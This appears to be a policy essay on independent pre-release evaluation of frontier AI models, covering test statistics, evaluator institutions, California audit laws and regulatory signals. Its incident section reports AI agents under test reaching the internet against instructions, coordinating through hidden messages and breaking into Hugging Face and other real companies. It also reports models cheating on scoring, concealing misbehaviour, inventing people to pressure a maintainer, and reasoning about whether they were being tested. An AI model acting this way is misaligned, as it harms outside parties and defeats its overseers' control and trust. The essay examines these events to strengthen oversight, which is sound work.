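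A model that steals the answer hasn't solved the problem, so METR normally marks the attempt as a failure. The case for counting it as a success is that the model might have been able to solve the problem honestly, and that breaking into a testing system is itself a worrying skill. Leaving out these attempts avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

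METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The outside evaluation therefore relied partly on the developer's own data for its main conclusion. If a law had set a threshold of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been above or below it depending on a scoring choice that METR had to make, so regulators would need to fix that choice in advance.

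### What ten failures can prove

Suppose Heron fails a hacking test ten times out of ten. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make such a result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the test:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

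For ten runs, this comes to about 26%. Heron could have a one-in-four chance of succeeding on each attempt and still fail all ten.

| Runs without a success | Highest success rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For larger numbers of runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives almost the same answer.

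Attackers can also try more than once. If Heron's true rate is at the limit in the table, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluators did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be much lower, but the evaluators can't tell that from their results.

Evaluators need 299 runs without a success to show, with 95% confidence, that a model's success rate is at most 1%. That is easy when a test lasts a minute, but on UK AISI's simulated network, at 100 million tokens per attempt, it could take almost 30 billion tokens. Evaluators will therefore have tight upper limits on success rates for small skills and loose ones for long attacks, which worry officials most.

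The formula accounts only for chance. It assumes that the runs are independent and that future users will work under the same conditions as the testers. If evaluators use a poor prompt 300 times, they can estimate precisely how Heron responds to that prompt, but not how it responds to better ones.

### Safeguards, report and decision

Heron's safeguards matter mainly if the model would be useful to an attacker without them. If it would be, evaluators switch the safeguards back on and try to get round them. Information from the developer speeds this up. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with details of known weaknesses and how the protections work.

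A clean result in a test of safeguards is no more conclusive than one in a test of ability. Several teams attacked Anthropic's Fable 5 for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the government learned of a narrower jailbreak within days of the launch.

The report should give the model version, the level of access, the number of attempts, the budget for each and how evaluators treated cheating. Without these details, "Heron failed the hacking test" could refer to ten short attempts or 300 long ones. The developer will also want to check it for trade secrets. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but accepts that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them.

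Decision-makers should read a clean result as an upper limit on the chance of success, such as "below 26%", and ask whether that limit is low enough for the harm in question. A 3% chance of success might be tolerable for stealing one company's customer list, but not for shutting down a power grid. If the limit is too high, the options include more test runs, stronger safeguards or a release to a small group of customers first.

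### When models under test attacked real systems

Evaluators measure a model's hacking ability by telling it to hack, often with its safeguards turned off. In 2026, several of these tests reached real companies and people.

The most serious case began inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May its AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) found a way to leave one another messages in an internal software store. They also used the store to reach the internet, which they were not supposed to access. In July, agents stuck on a hacking test called ExploitGym looked for solutions elsewhere. They used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

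The design of the test made this more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from that group. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking a real company because they believed that the scoring system also checked their method. It didn't, so the continued attacks did not improve their scores.

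OpenAI had several warnings. One of its teams saw activity on the message board in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

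OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins across six of those runs. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The third model broke into a company's application, but stopped once it identified the target as real. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

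Government testers had an incident too. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in July in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm and stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert. But it had deliberately left internet access on and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

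The rates were about one run in 23,500 for Anthropic and one in 12 for AISI, but they aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic searched a huge range of tests and AISI reported on a single hard exercise. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It trained the models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though the open internet connection does support it.

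#### What evaluators should have to do

A binding rule would give more people access to models without safeguards, and would do so more often. So lawmakers would have good reason to impose security duties on evaluators as well as developers, and the incidents suggest what those duties should be.

Evaluators should block internet access unless a test needs it, and then confirm that the block works. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access case by case. A person or an automated system should watch each test live and be able to stop it. The instructions should specify which systems the model may attack, and the model should have an acceptable way to give up. Evaluators should also have to tell affected companies quickly, since those companies may otherwise never find out.

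The same duties should apply to contractors. OpenAI has disclosed that two outside testing partners found its models going beyond intended boundaries. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular ran the test environment in one of those cases, in the Anthropic case, and in another case at Meta. A weakness at one widely used contractor can therefore affect several developers.

Software for isolating tests helps, but it isn't enough. AISI developed such software and helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt it. AISI was itself using isolated machines in July, and no agent broke out of them, because a route to the internet was already open. METR (2026) also reported its own near-misses, including one involving an endpoint it had accidentally exposed, and says it invested more in security as a result.

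Stricter isolation may make a model score lower than it would in a real attack, because attackers can look things up and download tools. Evaluators could supply the necessary tools inside the test and allow connections only to approved sites. Setting this up would take time, which is another reason to do as much as possible before the 30 days begin.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than usual, or do badly on purpose to seem harmless. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol doing a substantial amount of reasoning about its test environment. This makes good behaviour during a test harder to trust, though it doesn't mean that the model hid any abilities.

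Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the malicious package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. For this reason alone, training a model to act less cautiously whenever it suspects a test would be a bad idea.

The usual proposal is to give evaluators wider access to models. There is direct evidence that reasoning traces help, because investigators used them to learn what Mythos 5 was thinking. Traces are useful only while models write candidly. Training models against their traces could teach them to conceal their intentions, and METR praises OpenAI for not doing this. Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity could also look for signs of deliberate underperformance, but so far the only supporting evidence comes from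 work on open models.

Another remedy is to monitor how a model behaves in everyday use inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test. In June METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would probably catch worse. The Hugging Face attack a few weeks later weakens this argument, though a different model was mainly responsible. METR had also warned that it could become more worried if later models seemed to misbehave less, because they might have learned to avoid detection, and that a traditional pre-release test can't rule this out.

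### Abilities that arrive after release

Developers update models, and users connect them to new tools. A newer version of Mythos Preview did better on AISI's networks than the old one, but both had the same name. Better software around a model can also raise its performance even if the model doesn't change.

The remedy is to repeat the review, which the EU's Code and the American AI Security Act would both require in some circumstances. AISI's second round of tests is good evidence that repeating a review can catch a change. There is much less evidence on how often to repeat it. Evaluators could limit the work by running a short, fixed set of tests on every update and doing a full review only when the scores jump.

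Repeated review after release comes too late for open-weight models. Evaluators should therefore try to make these models more dangerous before release, as a capable attacker would, by training them further and giving them good tools.

### Danger before release

OpenAI never intended to release the internal research model that drove the Hugging Face attack, so a rule that applied only at release would not have required anyone outside the company to evaluate it.

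Legislators could require tests earlier, before internal deployment, as the SAFE AI Act would. This would cover a finished model that staff are about to use. It might not cover a model still in training, and OpenAI's agents first exchanged messages during a training run.

Outsiders could also inspect the company's records and practices. In August, two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher working for METR spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows that such access is practical, at least after something has gone badly wrong and the developer wants help explaining it.

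A more ambitious remedy is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The developer would have to explain why its model couldn't cause a disaster, or how staff would notice and stop the model in time. The reviewer could challenge the weakest step. A safety case suits models used inside the company better than a test score does, because the danger also depends on security, monitoring and staff. But there is little evidence yet that safety cases for frontier models would catch mistakes the developer missed.

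A safety case for OpenAI's June tests would presumably have relied on the claim that the test systems were isolated. They had not been isolated since May, and some OpenAI staff had seen signs of this. A reviewer who had only the safety case would probably have accepted the claim, but one who could also read the logs and question the staff would have had a fair chance of finding the mistake before the agents reached Hugging Face.

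## Which bodies could do the evaluating?

No existing body has everything the job requires. Government agencies have security clearances, and Congress could give them power to stop a release. Private evaluators have sometimes seen more of how AI companies work, but they are small and need the companies' permission for access. The most promising arrangements combine the two, and the hardest part of designing one is deciding who picks the tester and who pays.

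### Government testers

CAISI has plenty of testing experience, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that it still had no permanent legal standing. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. A future administration could presumably close it without asking Congress.

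Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days because White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the post. Giving up shares is a standard remedy for a conflict of interest. If that isn't enough, CAISI will struggle to hire from the few companies where people learn to build and test these models.

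The NSA has a firmer position and has the hacking skills and security clearances for the work. Its budget is classified, so outsiders can't judge how many people it could spare.

The workload under the executive order may be modest. David Sacks said officials meant it to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The American AI Security Act would give the agency more to do, and the agency would probably have to borrow specialists in chemical, biological and radiological weapons from elsewhere in government.

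Developers may also doubt that the NSA would be neutral, and Anthropic would have reason to. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which in March designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its models' guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware, and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May.

UK AISI has the best public record of the government testers, and the leading developers give it good access. The British government gave its forerunner £100 million in 2023, a large sum for a testing body. But the institute has no legal power over developers, and Congress would be unlikely to let a foreign agency decide whether an American company can launch a product.

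The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the four. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, though they also promote AI research and supervise other parts of the AI Act. It has not yet shown publicly that it can test a frontier model as well as UK AISI does. The Commission can use outside experts to provide any expertise the Office lacks.

### Private evaluators

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the nonprofit METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

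| Evaluator | Where its money comes from | Access it has had |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, with free computing credits from developers | Unreleased models, OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack, and now employee-like access at Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | Began as a nonprofit funded by donations | Less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025; from November 2026, a four-month project inside OpenAI |
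| Irregular | Investors, who put in $80 million in 2025, and paying clients | Builds and runs hacking tests for developers |
| Transluce | A nonprofit, funded mainly by donations | One of four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November |

METR took no fee from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. However, the work used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR could have paid for the computing itself, since $400,000 is less than 1% of the new commitments. But 24 investigations a year at that price would cost $9.6 million, or about 70% of everything METR received in 2024.

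The investigators also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. That isn't ideal, because related models might miss the same things.

Staffing probably limits evaluation more than money does. Apollo Research is putting six people inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months of work. Six new models came out in three months this spring. At that pace, a study as large as Apollo's for each model would occupy 48 people full-time, about as many as METR employs. Many releases are small upgrades that need much less attention, but the same few specialists would also have to build the tests and train new colleagues.

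Irregular, a security company whose clients include the developers, ran the test environment behind Anthropic's break-ins. UK AISI had an incident too, so this doesn't show that for-profit testers are worse in general, but a regulator should check an evaluator's security as carefully as its independence.

### Could private testers replace the government?

Representative Josh Gottheimer objects to relying on outside testers, arguing that they lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviewers. He is right about clearances for some questions, because answering them requires classified intelligence that METR cannot see.

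But security clearances are a smaller obstacle than they seem. Private contractors already do classified work for the government, so officials could clear selected evaluators. Much of the work doesn't require government secrets. For example, an evaluator investigating why OpenAI's agents escaped from a test needs the company's logs and interviews with its engineers.

Private capacity is limited but growing. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the field was "not robust enough right now". In the same article, Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, said it had grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million. Government agencies would have to compete for many of the same people, usually with lower salaries.

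The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), run by Miles Brundage, supports compulsory private audits for all frontier developers. Its US policy director, Nat Purser, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". If she is right, testers will need to study how a model was trained and how the company uses it, which is hard to do in a 30-day review of the finished product.

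AVERI's audits therefore don't compete much with Gottheimer's reviews. His argument is a good reason to keep government testers, but it does little to justify relying on them alone.

### California's verifiers and auditors

On September 9, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set rules for private testers. Neither obliges a developer to hire one.

SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called "independent verification organisations". The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for approving them and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

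A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must not depend on the company for its operations or management. Each year it must report to the state on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

The statute is less specific about when these verifiers test models than some press coverage, which describes them as testing before release. The criteria for approving verifiers concern their ability to assess a system "in operation", which more naturally describes one already in use. A developer could invite a verifier in before launch, but the law gives developers little reason to.

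Earlier versions of SB 813 offered a much stronger incentive (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). One would have let a developer defend itself against a lawsuit over injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved organisation had certified its model. Legislators later reduced this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed the presumption as well. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence in such a case.

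Removing the legal protection probably reduced demand for verifiers, but it was still sensible. A company hoping for immunity would have looked for the most lenient verifier, and people harmed by its model would have found it harder to win compensation.

AB 1405 regulates auditors more broadly. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from then on nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit is one of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures how well a model hacks might therefore not need to register.

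Registered auditors can't examine their own work or have financial ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, though ordinary fees are allowed. They also can't staff an audit with anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe anything they couldn't examine. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

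The rules are weaker for people moving from auditing to the companies they audit. An earlier version of the law would have barred individual auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Someone who hopes to work for OpenAI could audit it and apply as soon as the audit ends, which gives them a reason to make a good impression.

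The registry could be expensive for small evaluators. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' analysis of *AB 1405* (2025), the agency estimated that an earlier version of the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final law lets the agency charge registration fees up to its reasonable costs. If 25 auditors split an annual cost of $5 million equally, each would owe $200,000 a year, so California may need to subsidise the registry if it wants nonprofits to join.

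CNBC reports that lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards independent verification organisations. These bodies resemble the licensed private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act because Fathom, the policy nonprofit that introduced the idea in 2025, helped draft the bill.

### An industry self-regulator

The Trump administration has considered a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and fines those that break the rules. Its members pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

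Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI watchdog that, like Finra, would report to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set its safety standards. The plan broadly matched one from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body.

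The Trump administration has not yet created a new AI regulator. Officials circulated a draft executive order to create one, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

A self-regulator could pay competitive salaries, collect fees from all its members and send its own inspectors, so no developer would choose its own tester. Engineers from the industry could also update the tests faster than a legislature could.

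But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can expel one without threatening its own survival. An AI self-regulator would get most of its money from perhaps half a dozen developers, any of which could cause a crisis by leaving. Most brokers also can't leave FINRA, because federal law effectively requires membership. A president could encourage AI companies to join a similar body, but would probably need Congress to require it.

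The leading developers could also write rules that suit themselves. A requirement that costs $50 million a year might destroy a smaller competitor but would only inconvenience OpenAI. An AI self-regulator would need a government supervisor that could reject its rules, but the SEC has no obvious expertise in testing AI models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on September 12 to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

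Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack. Apollo has an interest in selling embedded evaluation, but the sequence of events at OpenAI supports its argument.

Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations published conditions that would make such arrangements credible. According to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), evaluators should control what they publish, subject to limited redactions, and have the same access as the developer's senior risk staff. They should have no other significant business with the developer, and their funding should continue even if they annoy it. Many of the signatories would benefit from more demand for evaluators, but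 most of these conditions would make their own work harder to corrupt.

Both companies have since taken steps, and both fall short of those conditions in places.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Employee-like access for a METR team | Selected models, data, records and staff, depending on the project |
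| Publication | METR will publish its risk assessments | Apollo will publish two reports; Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| Possible conflict | Anthropic pays Accenture and has a joint business group with it | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports when the company gave it deeper access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything about its safety work because some details would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

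Accenture is a more awkward choice. The consulting firm's specialist AI business, Faculty, is doing the work, and Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture could arguably meet that standard because it is large enough to survive losing one client, but it seems to fail the Forum's stricter rule against other significant business with the developer. An Accenture partner who writes a damaging report could still upset colleagues who are selling Anthropic's products.

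In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The public evidence doesn't settle who was right, but employees who fear losing their jobs may tell an evaluator less.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the deals don't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the deals as fulfilling the weaker White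 House accord it signed in September. Mowshowitz's criticism seems fair, since evaluators with access only to chosen projects can't investigate what the company left out.

The terms on publication could matter just as much. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is embarrassing. If an employee tells Apollo something, such as that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish it only after establishing it independently, for example from records, or getting OpenAI's formal confirmation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing.

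Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if its findings don't affect decisions. None of the published terms gives an evaluator power over a release. A government could change that by requiring a company to respond to serious findings before launch.

### When the company picks and pays its tester

Under most of these arrangements, the company being tested helps choose the tester. If an evaluator charges $1 million for each review and its main client releases four models a year, an alarming report might cost it $4 million the following year if the client switches to a more agreeable evaluator. Even without lying, an evaluator worried about that loss could run fewer test attempts, choose gentler wording or accept the developer's explanation of an odd result.

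Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, worries that private testers will begin "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients happy unless the government supervises them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the problem to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?"

California's ban on payments that depend on the result helps only a little, because the pressure on evaluators comes mostly from the hope of winning the next contract. Refusing the company's money doesn't fully remove the pressure either. METR gets its funding from donors, but it needs access from developers to do its work, and a developer that dislikes a report could offer less next time.

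### The Gujarat experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy for this problem in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

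The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, while the researchers changed several things at once for the rest. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. It also led plants to cut pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

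Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the incentives, rather than a better choice of auditors, seem to explain most of the improvement. But because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements.

#### Does it carry over to AI?

The basic conflict of interest is the same, and this is the best experimental evidence on how to reduce it. It suggests that lawmakers should worry about letting developers hire their own verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act would. But there is no evidence of widespread false reports by AI evaluators, and several differences make the result harder to apply to AI.

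AI evaluations are harder to check by repetition than smoke measurements, which should give similar results each time. Two honest evaluators can get very different results from the same model if they use different instructions or treat cheating differently, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate. A regulator that relied on repeat tests could therefore punish a careful evaluator for disagreeing with a worse one. Repeat tests would work best for narrow questions with fixed methods, such as whether a model solves a given hacking task within 100 attempts.

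Random assignment also works better with hundreds of plants and many auditors. The United States has only a few frontier developers and few evaluators able to test them. These evaluators also specialise, so a biology laboratory would be a poor choice to test a model's hacking ability. A regulator could choose at random from the qualified teams in each field, but some fields might have only two.

Developers have a stronger reason than factories to care who evaluates them, since a careless evaluator could leak a model worth billions. They should be able to object to a team because its security is poor, but not because it has a reputation for harsh reports.

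The cut in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish the worst offenders. If American officials can't act on a bad result, more honest reporting may change little. Central payment is the easiest part to copy, and even Anthropic accepts it in principle. When it announced that it would pay Accenture directly, it said funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

### Pairing a government body with private testers

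A government agency and a private evaluator can make up for some of each other's weaknesses, depending on how a law divides the work.

| Arrangement | What it solves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers report to officials who can restrict a model, as in the FRONTIER Act | Private testers lack legal power | The developer still picks and pays its verifier |
| Outside evaluators test before release and the EU AI Office can investigate, as under the EU's Code | A developer can't keep records from officials indefinitely | The developer still picks the evaluators |
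| The NSA or CAISI tests for hacking and weapons, while private evaluators study the company from inside | Private teams lack classified information, and officials lack time inside the company | Somebody must decide what happens if they disagree |
| A government agency assigns private evaluators and pays them from a pool of developers' fees | Evaluators no longer depend on the goodwill of the firm they test | The agency must choose good evaluators and keep politics out of its choices |

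The last arrangement deals most directly with the conflict of interest. Registration alone, as in Anthropic's draft bill, would not do so if developers could still choose their own evaluator from the list.

The last two could also work together. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model, plans to release it in March. In January, an agency picks one of three qualified teams at random and pays it from the common pool. The team spends two months studying Heron's training and the company's safeguards. In February, the NSA separately tests whether Heron can carry out attacks that matter to national security. A second private team then repeats a small sample of the first team's tests.

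CAISI would be a natural choice to run the pool, because it already works with developers and isn't an intelligence agency. It would first need a basis in statute and some protection for its director against dismissal. Otherwise, the White House might be able to pressure evaluators even if they no longer depended on OpenAI or Anthropic.

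## Which government steps show that a binding rule is coming?

A government step is good evidence of a coming rule if officials with no real plan for one would probably not have taken it. Speeches, leaked drafts and most newly introduced bills are therefore weak evidence. Money for testers, votes from both parties and a president's promise to sign a particular text are stronger evidence. Washington produced a lot of weak evidence in 2026. The November elections probably made a federal rule more likely, but Democrats will still be 30 House votes and 11 Senate votes short of overriding a veto.

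### Costly signals and cheap talk

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered an employer who can't tell able applicants from less able ones, since everybody claims to be able. In his example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one 1. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able one 1. Suppose the employer pays 2 to people with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. An able worker enrols because she spends 0.75 to gain 1, while a less able worker doesn't because she would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. The employer can now tell them apart, even if the education taught them nothing.

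Spending scarce money on testers or angering a friendly industry is better evidence that a binding rule is coming than a speech about AI safety. A speech is equally easy for a president who wants a binding rule and for one who only wants a good headline, but the second president has much less reason to spend the money or anger the industry. Education signals a worker's ability in a similar way, because it is harder for less able workers.

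A listener can still learn something from talk alone if the speaker wants roughly the same outcome, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). As their interests diverge, the listener can believe only vaguer messages. In the paper's best-known example, where the truth lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1, a speaker who wants the listener to settle on a point at least 0.25 above the truth can't credibly convey anything.

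In May, White House adviser Kevin Hassett compared AI review to drug approval, but no approval requirement followed. Such remarks are weak evidence that a binding rule is coming because they take little effort and don't commit officials to anything. Drafts are slightly stronger evidence because they take work, but officials can still abandon them quickly, as Trump did when he called off the signing on May 21.

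A bill's introduction is a weak sign that a binding rule is coming, because any member of Congress can introduce one. The House numbers its bills in order, so the FRONTIER Act's number, H.R. 9925, shows roughly how many other bills are competing for attention. A co-sponsor from the president's party is a better sign, since that member may have to defend the choice to party leaders.

Appropriations are more informative still. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised money for CAISI, but an authorisation only permits spending. An appropriation provides the money, usually at the expense of something else. Discussing one proposal with deemed clearance, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a compulsory CAISI review would bind only as far as the office had the staff and tools to keep up, which makes funding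 important. But Congress could fund CAISI generously and still leave testing voluntary, so new money is better evidence that testing will grow than that it will become compulsory.

A signed statute confirms that there will be a rule, but companies may still not know when they will have to obey it. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, and the institute noted in June that officials still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. A law that left the Commerce Department to define a "covered model" could have the same problem. The first fine or blocked launch would remove most of the doubt, but too late for a company that needed time to prepare.

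### How much should a step change an estimate?

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a step if a rule is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if no rule is coming.

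Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that, by the end of 2028, a federal law will require outside testing before release. A House committee then approves a bill with this requirement. If she thinks approval is twice as likely when a law is coming as when one isn't, her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.5, or a probability of 33%. If she thinks it is five times as likely, her odds rise to 1.25 and her probability to 56%.

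These inputs are invented. Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for frontier AI laws, and there have been too few laws to measure them well. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes the analyst ask how often she would see the step even if no rule were coming. If senators criticise AI companies every week, one more critical speech has a ratio close to 1 and should barely change her estimate.

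It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Five independent speeches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise the estimated probability of a binding rule from 20% to 38%. But if five senators are repeating a line that their leaders sent out that morning, their speeches should count as one and raise the estimate only to 23%.

A missing step is also evidence. Suppose the analyst sees an 80% chance of no committee vote by the summer of 2027 if no law is coming, and a 30% chance if one is. If summer arrives without a vote, the likelihood ratio is 0.375 (30% divided by 80%), and her probability of a law falls from 20% to about 9%.

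### Past steps that failed or did not last

California's SB 1047 got further than any federal frontier AI bill has. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins in August 2024, but those votes did not guarantee that it would become law, because Governor Gavin Newsom could still veto it. He did so that September, objecting that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

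A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author, Scott Wiener. New York's governor likewise agreed to the RAISE Act only after legislators dropped its ban on unreasonably risky models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. SB 1047 was therefore a fairly good sign that California would regulate frontier developers, but a poor guide to how strict the rules would be. Wiener will enter the US House in January, and Crowell & Moring report that he wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

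Unlike a bill, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 put duties into force. It required companies training the largest models to report on their plans and safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reporting routine, but had not finalized it when Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued. The rescission was easy to foresee because the 2024 Republican platform had promised it. If Congress had written the same duties into a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal them.

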